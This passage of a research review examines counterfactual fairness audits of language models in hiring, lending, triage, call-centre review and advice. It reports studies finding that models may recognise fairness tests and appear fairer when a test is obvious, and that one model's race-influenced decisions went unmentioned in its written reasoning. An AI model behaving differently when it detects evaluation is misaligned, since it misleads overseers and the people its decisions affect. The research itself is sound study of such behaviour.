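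| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.14 for Black names | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 0.67 for Black names | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 5.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini has almost no gap between group averages, yet its decision changed in 7.4% of pairs, a higher rate than for the openly biased GPT-3.5-turbo. Gemma-4-31B has a larger gap but changed its decision much less often. GPT-5.4-mini is therefore the better choice by group averages, though someone who cares about individuals might prefer Gemma.

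These flip rates show at most that names affect these models' decisions, not that race accounts for every change. A model on an outside company's servers can give conflicting answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so some flips may not have been caused by the name. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, treat the decisions as deterministic, and report no repeated runs. Two white names might also have produced as many flips as a white name and a Black one.

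### Adding a real company

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested what happens when a hiring prompt includes details that an employer might add. They gave models real résumés under different names, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With short prompts, these instructions kept the gaps between names close to zero.

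They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Given Meta's details, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Women also gained relative to men, generally by less. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

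Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, and the gap stayed about the same size, which suggests that those phrases were not mainly responsible for it. They also found gaps for General Motors and Palantir.

Hiding names did not eliminate the bias. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models they tested favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. A college can signal things other than race, but a correction the researchers had built from names alone also shrank this gap, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

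The correction finds the direction in which a model's activations differ between, say, Black and white names, and moves the activations for every input to the midpoint along that direction. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in the open models tested. Most models' performance fell only slightly, but one lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge.

Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender on 63 résumés, but neither ever appeared in its written reasoning, so reading the model's explanations would not have revealed the bias.

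### Loans and medical triage

Most of this research is about hiring, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also covered consumer credit and emergency medicine. They tested three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two whose weights anyone can download (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). This is the most recent audit described here, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

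For each of the three fields, the study paired each of 12 invented profiles with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated each application from 1 to 5 and, in a separate request, accepted or rejected it. They also ranked applications in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests in total.

In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 lower to 0.2 higher. Loan approvals and decisions to send a patient to urgent care showed no significant differences either. On the five-point scale, Black names scored higher than white names by 0.047 in hiring, 0.045 in lending and 0.003 in triage.

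Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 comparisons like these, so chance would probably have made one or two look significant. After they corrected for this, none of the 36 was significant. The lending difference would have been significant if tested alone, so there may be a real but tiny advantage for Black applicants. In triage, the test could reliably have detected a difference as small as 0.026 rating points, so any average effect of a Black name on these ratings is probably very small.

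That result covers only short prompts, with 12 profiles per field and names as the only clue. Individual patients could also be affected even though the average is near zero.

Noise causes a further problem when an audit compares many groups. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tester who compares the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. Six noisy numbers spread out more than two do, so even if only chance separates the groups, the gap among six is on average about 2.25 times as large. A perfectly even-handed model would therefore seem to have a disparity more than double the noise.

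Morla and colleagues corrected for this in 7,909 decisions by four models, again in hiring, lending and triage. In four of the hiring conditions, a randomisation test showed that outcomes depended on the group, although the gap between groups was within the range expected from noise. The researchers present the correction as their contribution and make no general claim about how fair the models are.

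### Choosing between two people

In many real decisions, people compete for a single place. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report published by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people in 24 scenarios. Being chosen was good in half of the scenarios, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and bad in the other half, such as a layoff or an eviction. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

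Each person had a document, such as an application letter or a manager's report. Every pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so men and women had equally good documents overall. In 23,983 choices with a good outcome, the models picked the same documents 56.4% of the time under a woman's name and 43.6% under a man's.

When Rozado removed the line that stated the person's gender and left only the name, women's share fell to 54.1%. Two of the twelve good outcomes, priority for medical treatment and an organ transplant, showed no significant gender difference. For bad outcomes, the models chose men only 51.3% of the time. Ethnicity mattered much less than gender. White candidates were chosen slightly less often when the prompt stated ethnicity, and the difference disappeared when it gave only names.

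The gender gap of 12.8 points is not comparable with the much smaller gaps in the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, because swapping the labels in Rozado's test changes both candidates at once and a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a win. A model that judges two good candidates separately might accept both, whatever their gender, but one that must pick between them may do so for a trivial reason. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favoured female names when comparing two résumés but came close to parity when they judged each résumé separately.

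Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, found that the test format can reverse the direction of the bias. The 14 models tested favoured minority claimants when rating appeals for charitable aid individually but penalised some minority groups when ranking appeals side by side. The effects were small in both formats. According to Vohra and Ravikiran, Black claimants gained 0.09 rating points, and the largest ranking penalty was 0.067 of a position, for Asian claimants.

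Vohra and Ravikiran designed their study to test whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and triage, and did not find it. After they added more data on hiring, Black candidates' average rank differed from white candidates' by 0.008 of a position. This estimate was precise enough to rule out a hiring penalty as large as Lukk's, but the lending and triage data were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size.

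Two differences in design may explain the conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, while the earlier ranking audits forced the model to put everyone in order. The materials may matter too. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's aid appeals through their five models, both effects were in the same direction as in the original, although neither was statistically significant.

Ties also limit what a ranking test can detect. When the models ranked four copies of one application under names from different racial groups, they always tied all four. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so such a test cannot reveal whether a model has a preference about race. Vohra and Ravikiran had to estimate racial differences from groups of applications that differed in quality.

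The models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked an open-ended question about what a request was for, the models described 89% of the identical sets as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the sets that varied in quality. Lukk found gaps several times larger in disguised tests than in obvious ones, so an obvious test may make a model look fairer than it is. Recognising the test is less likely to explain the small gaps in individual ratings, because the models described none of those requests as fairness tests.

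The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their demographic group. In Rozado's favourable scenarios, the person listed first won 57.2% of the time, a slightly bigger advantage than being a woman. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first of four candidates improved a person's ranking by 0.11 of a position, about twice their largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. If an employer shuffles the list, order favours no group but still determines who gets some of the jobs. Rozado recommends averaging several runs with the candidates in random order.

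### Judging workers

Call centres now use language models to review their staff. The model reads a transcript, answers questions such as whether the agent greeted the customer, and writes feedback. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. All three work at Observe.AI, which sells call-centre software. Their paper first appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover models released later that year.

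They changed 13 things about the transcripts or the information that came with them:

- **Identity:** the agent's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability.
- **Context:** past performance, the agent's job title, the type of customer, earlier coaching notes, or details such as the time of the call.
- **Style:** how direct, polite, formal or emotionally expressive the agent was.

Depending on the model, the yes-or-no answers changed in 5.4% to 13.0% of comparisons. Larger models generally changed fewer answers, but the most accurate models were not always the most consistent. On average, changing the agent's gender flipped 6.8% of answers and changing an ethnic name flipped 6.0%. When the transcript also included linguistic cues, such as a few words of Spanish from a Hispanic agent, the flip rate rose to 9.7%. Information about past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4%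 of answers.

The overall range is a poor measure of discrimination because only four of the 13 changes concern a protected attribute. Some of the others might reasonably affect a review. For example, replacing "I see" with a heartfelt apology could change the right answer to whether the agent acknowledged a customer's concern. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues treat every such change in the answer as unfair.

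The figures for gender and ethnicity are more relevant but, like any flip rates, they do not show who benefits. They also include flips that a repeated run would have produced. One example of a gender change, from "Michael" to "Priya", also changes the apparent ethnicity. The comparison between names alone and names with linguistic cues is easier to interpret, because run-to-run variation affects both. Either the models respond more strongly to how people speak than to their names, or adding more text causes more flips.

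### Advice and conversation

Most people use chatbots to get help for themselves rather than to make decisions about others. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so OpenAI studied whether it responds differently to users depending on their names. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages of real chats and generated responses to each as if users with different names had sent it. They tested six models, all now replaced, and analysed 66 common tasks.

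Eloundou and colleagues used another language model to compare the responses and check whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Because responses vary by chance, Mary will sometimes be told to become a doctor and John a nurse, so they subtracted the rate of these reversed cases from the rate of stereotyped ones.

The net rate for gender was below 0.1% across random English prompts and highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo's rate exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The accuracy and clarity of the responses did not differ significantly between groups. Human raters largely agreed with the model's judgements about gender but agreed less about race, so the lower rates for racial stereotypes are less reliable.

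The averages can hide a strong effect on a particular prompt. One user asked for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of teaching and engineering projects depended on the user's name. When Eloundou and colleagues replaced "5" with "some", the difference disappeared.

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) looked at tone in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and attributed each one to eight people who differed in age, gender and immigrant status. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and a January 2024 version of GPT-4, both already old when the study began in December 2025.

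Neither model refused any request. GPT-4 used cautious words such as "might" more often with young US-born men than with older US-born women, averaging 0.73 compared with 0.40. Llama's responses were less positive towards older immigrant women than towards young immigrant men, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1.

This evidence is weak, and Amiri-Margavi and colleagues rightly call their results exploratory. They compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for two models, a total of 224 tests. About 11 of these would have a p-value below 0.05 even if identity made no difference, and the researchers did not correct for this. The smallest p-value they report for hedging is 0.012. They also collected only one response per prompt. They describe the hedging figures as rates per 100 words, but the figures are all multiples of one thirtieth and so look like average counts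 per response. If so, the hedging gap is ten cautious words across 30 replies.

### Are newer models fairer?

The hiring study by Gao and colleagues offers the best comparison over time, because every model saw the same applications. Gender gaps did shrink. Their average size was 2.3 points for the four models from 2024 and 0.4 points for the four from 2026. (I leave out Claude Haiku 4.5, which the study dates to 2024 but which came out in October 2025.)

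Race gaps show no such trend. They averaged 1.0 points in 2024 and 0.9 in 2026, and the 2024 average is mostly due to one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to favouring Black names and then to almost no gap, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The claim that bias changed direction after 2023 also depends on a single older model.

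Other early audits disagree about the direction of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran list several that presented one application at a time, and some found an advantage for women and minorities while others found a penalty for minorities. These studies used different models, applications and measures, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. Claude 2.0 dates from the same year as GPT-3.5-turbo but favoured non-white applicants, which suggests that the developer's training matters as well as the date.

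Gao and colleagues attribute the change to the training that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text, but they did not test this. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the people who rate a model's answers may prefer certain outcomes, or that the model may overgeneralise from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Eloundou and colleagues provide more direct evidence that this training matters, though for stereotypes instead of decisions. Harmful gender stereotypes were 3 to 12 times as common before the final stage of training as after it.

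### How much do context, wording and instructions matter?

Two of the hiring studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both asked it for a yes or no answer. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 0.37 points in favour of Black names, while Karvonen and Marks found a gap of at least 6 points once they had added Meta's details. Gao and colleagues' prompts already included a firm's name and location, so those details alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Karvonen and Marks also used a description of the company's culture, real résumés and instructions against bias. Their comparison shows that the company details widened the gap, but not which detail was responsible.

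The same uncertainty applies to the small effects that Vohra and Ravikiran found in 2026 models. Their prompts contained no employer, bank or hospital. The newer models may be fairer than those of 2025, or the shorter prompts may have failed to reveal a bias. Researchers could find out only by testing the newer models with realistic prompts.

Asking a model to reason first has no consistent effect. In Karvonen and Marks's test, reasoning first removed the racial gap that adding details about Meta had caused, but the gap came back when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning for two models, the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, though they describe this test as exploratory.

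Instructions against discrimination seemed very effective at first. Tamkin and colleagues told Claude 2.0 either that discrimination was illegal or that it should ignore demographic information. Each instruction reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would move a 50% chance by about 4 percentage points. The model's decisions otherwise changed little and had a correlation of about 0.92 with the originals.

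Later results were less encouraging. Karvonen and Marks tested four instructions, including one from Tamkin and colleagues, and the large gaps still appeared. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that instructions to be fair made call reviews only modestly more consistent. So an employer cannot assume that an instruction that works in a short test will also work in a longer prompt.

Rewording a prompt has usually mattered less than adding information to it. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their descriptions in several styles, and the model favored the same groups each time. Emotional language made the differences between groups larger, and a formal list of facts made them smaller.

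When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of one rewritten instruction was −0.01. They had at first seemed to find a much stronger effect, with Black candidates rated 0.32 points lower than white candidates under the new wording. But their schedule had accidentally given Black names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names.

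## Does changing a name or a word test the original definition?

A paired-prompt test changes a demographic marker and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The original definition also requires changing everything that depends on group membership. In the Red Car example, this difference reverses the result.

A driver with A = 1 and U = 1 has a liking for red cars of X = 2A + U = 3. The insurer's fair rule was X − 2A, and the rule that overcharged one race was 0.5X − 0.5. The table shows what each rule predicts for this driver and for two imagined alternatives.

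| Rule | Actual driver (A = 1, X = 3) | Only A changes (A = 0, X = 3) | X changes too (A = 0, X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X − 2A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5X − 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fair rule fails and the unfair one passes when only A changes, but the results reverse when X changes along with A. The fair rule's prediction of 3 in the middle column is right, because someone with A = 0 and X = 3 has U = 3 and drives much more aggressively.

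A paired-prompt test compares f(x, a) with f(x, a′). The original definition compares f(x, a) with f(x′, a′), where x′ is the record the same person would have had in the other group. The test therefore measures a marker's direct effect on the model, while the definition concerns the total effect of A, including its effects on the rest of the person's record.

A predictor passes the paired test on every possible record only if A does not affect its output. A perfect result therefore amounts to fairness through unawareness. A language model that ignores the names on law school applications passes, no matter how much unequal schooling has lowered some applicants' scores.

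The difference is easy to miss when the formulas look alike. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, the non-demographic text of a prompt "plays the role of the observed context". This text stays the same in both prompts of a pair, whereas the original formula allows parts of the observed context to take new values in the counterfactual world. Morla and colleagues are more careful, describing their name swaps as "not the structural-causal-model counterfactual of Kusner et al."

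### What the test gains

Changing a name or word in a prompt is a true experiment on the model. The tester chooses the name or word, so no hidden factor can influence both it and the rest of the prompt. The tester doesn't have to work out how race affects schooling, housing or arrests, or defend a set of equations describing those effects.

The tester can also observe the model's responses to both versions. No one can see the exam score an applicant would have earned in another group, and an employer who has read one version of a résumé will remember it when reading the other. A language model that starts each request afresh retains nothing from the first version, so the tester can run both as often as necessary. The tester can therefore measure the effect on a single application, which is usually impossible in experiments on people.

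For some questions, the direct effect is also the right one to measure. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) presents a method that edits concepts in a question to check whether a model's explanations match the real causes of its answers. The method uses direct effects because an explanation should mention the concepts that influenced the answer directly, not those that only influenced other concepts. An applicant who wants to know whether a model marked them down for their name is likewise asking about a direct effect.

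### When the two tests agree

If nothing else in the prompt depends on A, then x′ = x and the two comparisons are the same. For example, if a customer asks for a refund because a parcel arrived late, the delivery dates presumably don't depend on the customer's race, so the name is the only part of the prompt that would have been different.

Invented job applications meet this condition by design. When a tester pairs every made-up profile with every name, the profiles are independent of race. A model that ignores the names is then counterfactually fair to these invented applicants, but it may still be unfair to real ones, whose records do depend on race. Likewise, the insurer's rule 0.5X − 0.5 would be fair to invented drivers whose liking for red cars did not depend on A.

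The paired test is also appropriate if we consider it acceptable for a protected attribute to affect the decision through the record. Path-specific fairness then rules out only the direct effect, just as the Berkeley version held an applicant's department fixed. A company can therefore use a paired-prompt test if it considers exam scores a legitimate basis for decisions, whatever produced them. It should state that judgement openly, because someone who thinks unequal schooling makes the scores unfair has no reason to accept the result.

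A company that wants only the direct effect still faces a problem, because it can change a person's group only by changing words. Yang and colleagues call every such change a compound treatment, because it alters the group and the wording together. There are many ways to tell a model that a patient is a woman, and "the effect of gender" has a single value only if they all have the same effect.

Yang and colleagues reran the 70 decision scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues on two Llama models. Describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a yes by as much as 1.00, similar to the original results for Claude 2.0. But none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. The test could not separate the effect of race from that of rewording, so it does not show that the models ignored race.

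### Templates that state a person's race

Some tests explicitly name the group by filling a blank in a fixed sentence. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found that such templates make models appear biased against White people, and they doubt that the bias is real.

They used three sets of templates and six racial groups:

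- sentences with a positive, neutral or negative tone, such as one praising a show of a group's heritage;
- neutral job descriptions, such as what an Asian or White cartoonist does;
- short positive, neutral or negative statements about a person.

They used 11,855 labelled examples to train ten models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, to classify the tone of a sentence. They trained each model five times to obtain 95% confidence intervals. They also gave the first set of templates to six models as ordinary prompts, without this training.

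They calculated how often a model misclassified positive or neutral sentences about each group as negative, then subtracted the average across all groups. For example, if a model misclassified 12% of such sentences about White people and the average was 8%, the gap would be 4 percentage points. They calculated a similar gap for sentences misclassified as positive.

On the first set, most of the ten trained models misread sentences about White people as negative significantly more often than average, and all ten misread them as positive significantly less often. On the job descriptions, all ten models also gave fewer wrongly positive readings for White people, but only the RoBERTa and Llama 2 models gave more wrongly negative ones. The gaps on the third set were similar but smaller. Prompting the models produced much the same pattern, with more uncertainty.

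Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that the cause is markedness, the habit of naming some groups and leaving others implied. American writers often mention that a president is Black but rarely that a president is White. A template containing "White president" is therefore unusual compared with the models' training text, which may distort their answers.

They have not tested this explanation directly, which would require training a model from scratch on text that marks every group consistently. They did find similar irregularities for gender and sexuality groups that usually go unmarked. But in several models, sentences about African Americans produced gaps much like those for White people. Markedness cannot easily explain both sets of gaps, because writers usually do mark African Americans.

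The templates may also have a simpler flaw, because they use phrases such as "White heritage" that White supremacists also use. A model that classifies praise for White heritage as negative may be responding to that association. Swapping the group in such sentences would then produce asymmetric counterfactuals, like "black power" and "white power". This would also be consistent with the weaker negative gaps for job descriptions. Whether or not the templates have this flaw, these gaps are poor evidence of how a model would treat a White or Black applicant.

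One proposed remedy is to test "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO" and "a Black CEO", which would separate the effect of mentioning race from the effect of the particular race. Kohankhaki and colleagues have not tried this, and they point out that nobody knows whom a model associates with "a CEO" when no race is given.

Models seem to differ in what race they assign to a user when the prompt contains no demographic cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess a user's race. Without a cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed White almost every time, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". Comparing a prompt without a cue to one about a Black person may therefore amount to comparing White and Black people in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, but not in GPT-5.2.

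Another remedy is to use texts whose authors or subjects have identified their own group, so the tester adds no label. Kohankhaki and colleagues report that earlier studies of this kind did not show the strange pattern. But these texts differ in more than group membership, so the tester can no longer compare two versions of the same text.

### What a name tells a model

Using a name to indicate race avoids odd phrasing like "a White CEO", but a name can suggest much more than race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) lists social class, regional origin and when a person's family immigrated. *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) adds religion, nationality and age. When Morla and colleagues checked how the names they used were perceived, the intended race was almost always clear, but perceived class was closely correlated with race.

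A model that favours Emily over Lakisha might therefore be responding to class. The effects of race and class could also cancel out. If a name raises an applicant's score by two points because of race and lowers it by two because of class, the test finds no difference. The distinction may not matter much to the applicant, since neither race nor class is a good reason to reject someone, but it matters to a tester who wants to draw a conclusion about race or correct the cause of the difference.

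Class may be a smaller problem in experiments on human employers. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) attributes to race and sex nearly all the variation in how employers responded to 76 first names. Language models may not react to names the same way.

Names can also be too weak a signal of race. Tonneau and colleagues put first names associated with Black Americans in the prompt as a stored memory about the user. Llama 3.1 inferred that the user was Black in only 5% to 11% of cases, depending on the list of names, and GPT-5.2 did so in 9% to 36%. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, both models recognised it more than 99% of the time. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, by contrast, every model tested classified the names as intended. That study also used surnames, which may explain part of the difference.

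Weak recognition can make a bias look smaller than it is. Suppose a model changes its decision by ten percentage points when it takes someone to be Black, but recognises this from a name only 20% of the time. If the name has no other effect, the test will find a difference of two points. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure recognition in their audit, and they acknowledge that weak recognition could have reduced the small differences they found.

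The usual remedy is to signal the same group in several ways. Tonneau and colleagues did this with 14.8 million prompts asking whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race, which the researchers signalled through first names, African American English, earlier conversations or a direct statement.

Different lists of names had nearly identical effects, with a correlation of 0.99, but dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with the other cues. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced clearly opposite racial differences. A test using one cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference 32.4% of the time. This is not an error rate, because the majority could also be wrong.

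Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each cue separately and checking what else it changes. In their results, for example, OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. OLMo 2 must have been responding to the language itself. Averaging all the cues would combine this effect with responses to race, so the average would have no clear meaning.

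### Clues elsewhere in the text

Changing a name can leave other clues in place, such as a women's college or a community festival, and these may contradict the new name. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much such clues reveal. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, differing only in a section on activities and interests. This section suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or no particular background.

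Nine models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average, although every résumé listed English as the only language. They always recognised the most explicit clues, but their success with the faintest ones ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%.

These clues had little effect on how the models scored applicants. The average difference between minority and Anglo backgrounds was below 0.13 points out of 100. This suggests that leftover clues may not spoil every name test, but the shortlisting results were not very informative because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

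A name can also shape the rest of a document before the test begins. Leininger and Veit (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write résumés from anonymous job profiles, varying only the applicant's name. If a tester later changes the name on one of these résumés, the rest of the text may still reflect the original name, in which case the test does not measure that part of the name's effect.

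One remedy is to replace all the clues together. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), researchers removed names, colleges, titles, pronouns, and references to spouses, children and ethnic background from real applications. They then added details that consistently suggested one group. Model-written rewrites, like those of Fryer and colleagues, can serve the same purpose.

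Chen and Xiao's results show the limits of deleting clues to a person's background. Software can easily remove a name or a language field, but cultural clues may run through whole paragraphs, and deleting those paragraphs also affects the decision. When the models had to choose between a résumé with the activities section and one without it, they picked the one with the section about 59% to 65% of the time, depending on the background it suggested.

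Replacing more clues also changes what the test measures. A women's college may reveal an applicant's sex, but it is also where the applicant earned a degree. Someone has to decide whether to treat the college as a marker of sex or as a qualification, which is the kind of causal and moral judgement the paired-prompt test seemed to avoid.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a fairness test. Lukk asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people appealing for aid. When the appeals differed only in a name that signalled race, the median model split the money equally every time.

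Lukk then disguised the test by giving each person a different story. The design still balanced the stories between the groups across all the prompts. The median rate of equal splits fell to 2%, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. The gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

The models may have recognised the obvious test, or learned to be careful with prompts that resemble known bias tests. Lukk also allows that equal shares may be the right answer to identical appeals. Lukk argues that the behaviour was specific to race and gender because models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the hardship. But the cause of hardship, unlike a name, could be a reason to give more or less. A hobby or neighbourhood is a better control, and Vohra and Ravikiran's models also tied candidates who differed in those.

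Random variation may also explain part of the larger gap in the disguised test. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so random differences in either direction raise the average above zero. Different stories create such variation, but equal splits leave none.

Forbidding ties doesn't solve the problem. When Chen and Xiao forbade them, the models appeared to select minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. Most of this gap came from the order and content of the résumés, and it disappeared once ties were allowed.

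Other experiments have directly varied the cues that might show a model it is being tested. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six models to choose pronouns for people with features such as a moustache. Adding instructions or mentioning gender shifted about half of the pronoun probability on average, generally from "he" towards "they". But asking for a "gendered pronoun" also changes the question, so the shift does not necessarily mean that the models recognised a test.

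In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias. This is stronger evidence that knowing about a test can change a model's behaviour. But the study measured bias from a model's own values, not from anyone's demographic group, and most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test when they weren't told about it.

It is also hard to tell what a model has recognised. Given a list of possible purposes, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit classified 70% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests, but they also classified 74% of comparisons with no demographic contrast that way. The list probably prompted many of these answers, since the rate was only 2% with the open question.

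Sending the two versions of an application in separate requests keeps the model from comparing them directly. Lukk's method of disguising the test hides its purpose further, but it gives each person a different story. The tester can then estimate average differences between groups, but can no longer check whether the same application would have received the same decision under another name.

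## Can a language model be tested or corrected with an explicit causal model?

A developer can train a language model to ignore names without using a causal model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* does this with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Software rewrites each answer to fit the other person in the pair, a second model scores both answers as replies to the same prompt, and training narrows the gap between the scores. But like a word swap, this method leaves any effects of race or sex on the rest of the prompt unchanged. Several researchers have tried to add the missing causal model.

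### Rewriting the prompt before answering

Counterfactual data augmentation is a common remedy for biased classifiers. For each training text, a developer adds copies in which the person belongs to another group, then trains on the originals and the copies. Users of a finished commercial model usually can't retrain it, but they could rewrite each input so that the person belongs to a randomly chosen group, and give the model that version. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2025) shows that this random rewriting does not protect individuals.

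The earlier exam example shows why. An applicant passes if A + U is at least 3, U is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the school predicts success for everyone who passes. Someone with U = 2 passes if A = 1 and fails if A = 0. Suppose a rewriter picks a group at random and generates an exam result for that group, using only the applicant's actual group and whether they passed.

- If A = 1, this applicant has passed. Half the time the rewriter keeps the group, and the pass stands. Otherwise it imagines a pass with probability two thirds, since U could be 2, 3 or 4. The chance of a favourable prediction is 5/6.
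- If A = 0, the applicant has failed. By the same reasoning, the chance is 1/6.

The average chance across all applicants is one half, whichever group we put them in. The rewriting has removed the average effect of A, but this applicant's chances still depend heavily on A.

Cotta and Maddison therefore propose stratified invariance, which uses an extra measurement S:

P(Ŷ_A←a = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ_A←a′ = y | S = s) for all a, a′, s and y.

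This criterion constrains only the population average if S is the same for everyone, but it protects each individual if S contains all the randomness behind the prediction. A rewriter given U = 2 would always produce a pass with A = 1 and a failure with A = 0, so the applicant's chance would be one half in both worlds.

The requirement can be tested if group membership A is as good as random among people with the same value of S, and every group appears at each value of S. Under these conditions, the requirement holds exactly when the prediction is independent of A given S. This independence is demographic parity when there is no S, and equalized odds when S is the true outcome Y.

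Their method, out-of-context prompting, has four steps:

1. Ask the language model to remove every sign of the protected attribute from the text.
2. Pick a group at random and ask the model to write it back in.
3. Ask for a prediction from the rewritten text.
4. Repeat, usually three times, and take the majority answer.

The model receives S as secret information during the rewriting, or predicts S if it is unknown. The method also assumes that the model can produce the text that would have existed if the person had belonged to the other group. Cotta and Maddison call this their strongest assumption, because training data rarely contain both versions of a text.

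They tried the method on nine attributes with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, which have all since been replaced. It reduced bias in 23 of the 27 combinations of attribute and model, while the best of six fairness instructions from Tamkin and colleagues reduced it in 14. Predictive performance changed little on average. The individual comparisons are noisy because each used only 200 examples. Where S was the real label, each combination of group and label had about 50 people, so a difference between groups had a standard error of up to ten percentage points.

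The bias score is also a group measure. To test protection for individuals, Cotta and Maddison used artificial prompts about people's favourite animals, colours and foods, for which they knew all the background variables. Predictions generally became more consistent as S included more of these variables, but they never became completely consistent.

### Comparing generated people with a survey

A predictor supplies one number about a person whose other features are already fixed. A language model that writes a story about someone may also make up their education and income, so a disparity can enter at several points. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, locates it by handing over more of the story in stages. For race and marijuana use, the stages are:

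1. Take a real person's race, sex, age, education and income from a survey, and have the model supply only whether the person uses marijuana.
2. Take only race, sex and age from the survey, and have the model supply the rest.
3. Have the model make up the whole person.

A second language model extracts the facts from each story. Plečko then estimates the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race at each stage and compares them with the effects in the survey. If a difference first appears at the second stage, it comes from how the model generates education and income.

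Plečko tested ten open models on American survey data about marijuana use, diabetes and salaries, sampling 8,192 people for each topic. This gave 27 effects per model. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of effects were larger than in the survey, 30% to 59% were smaller, and 7% to 44% had the opposite sign.

In the survey data, the direct effect of race made Black and Hispanic people 3.8 percentage points less likely than white people to use marijuana, but it made them 4.3 points more likely when Gemma 3 27B supplied the values for education, income and marijuana use. Qwen 3.5 27B reversed both the direct and indirect effects of race on diabetes.

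The count of reversals overstates the problem because it includes changes too small to matter. For example, Gemma's indirect effect on marijuana use was −0.4 points, compared with 0.2 in the survey, and neither differs significantly from zero. Matching the survey perfectly would also not make a model fair, because the model would reproduce the disparities in American society that the survey records.

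### Writing from an adjusted record

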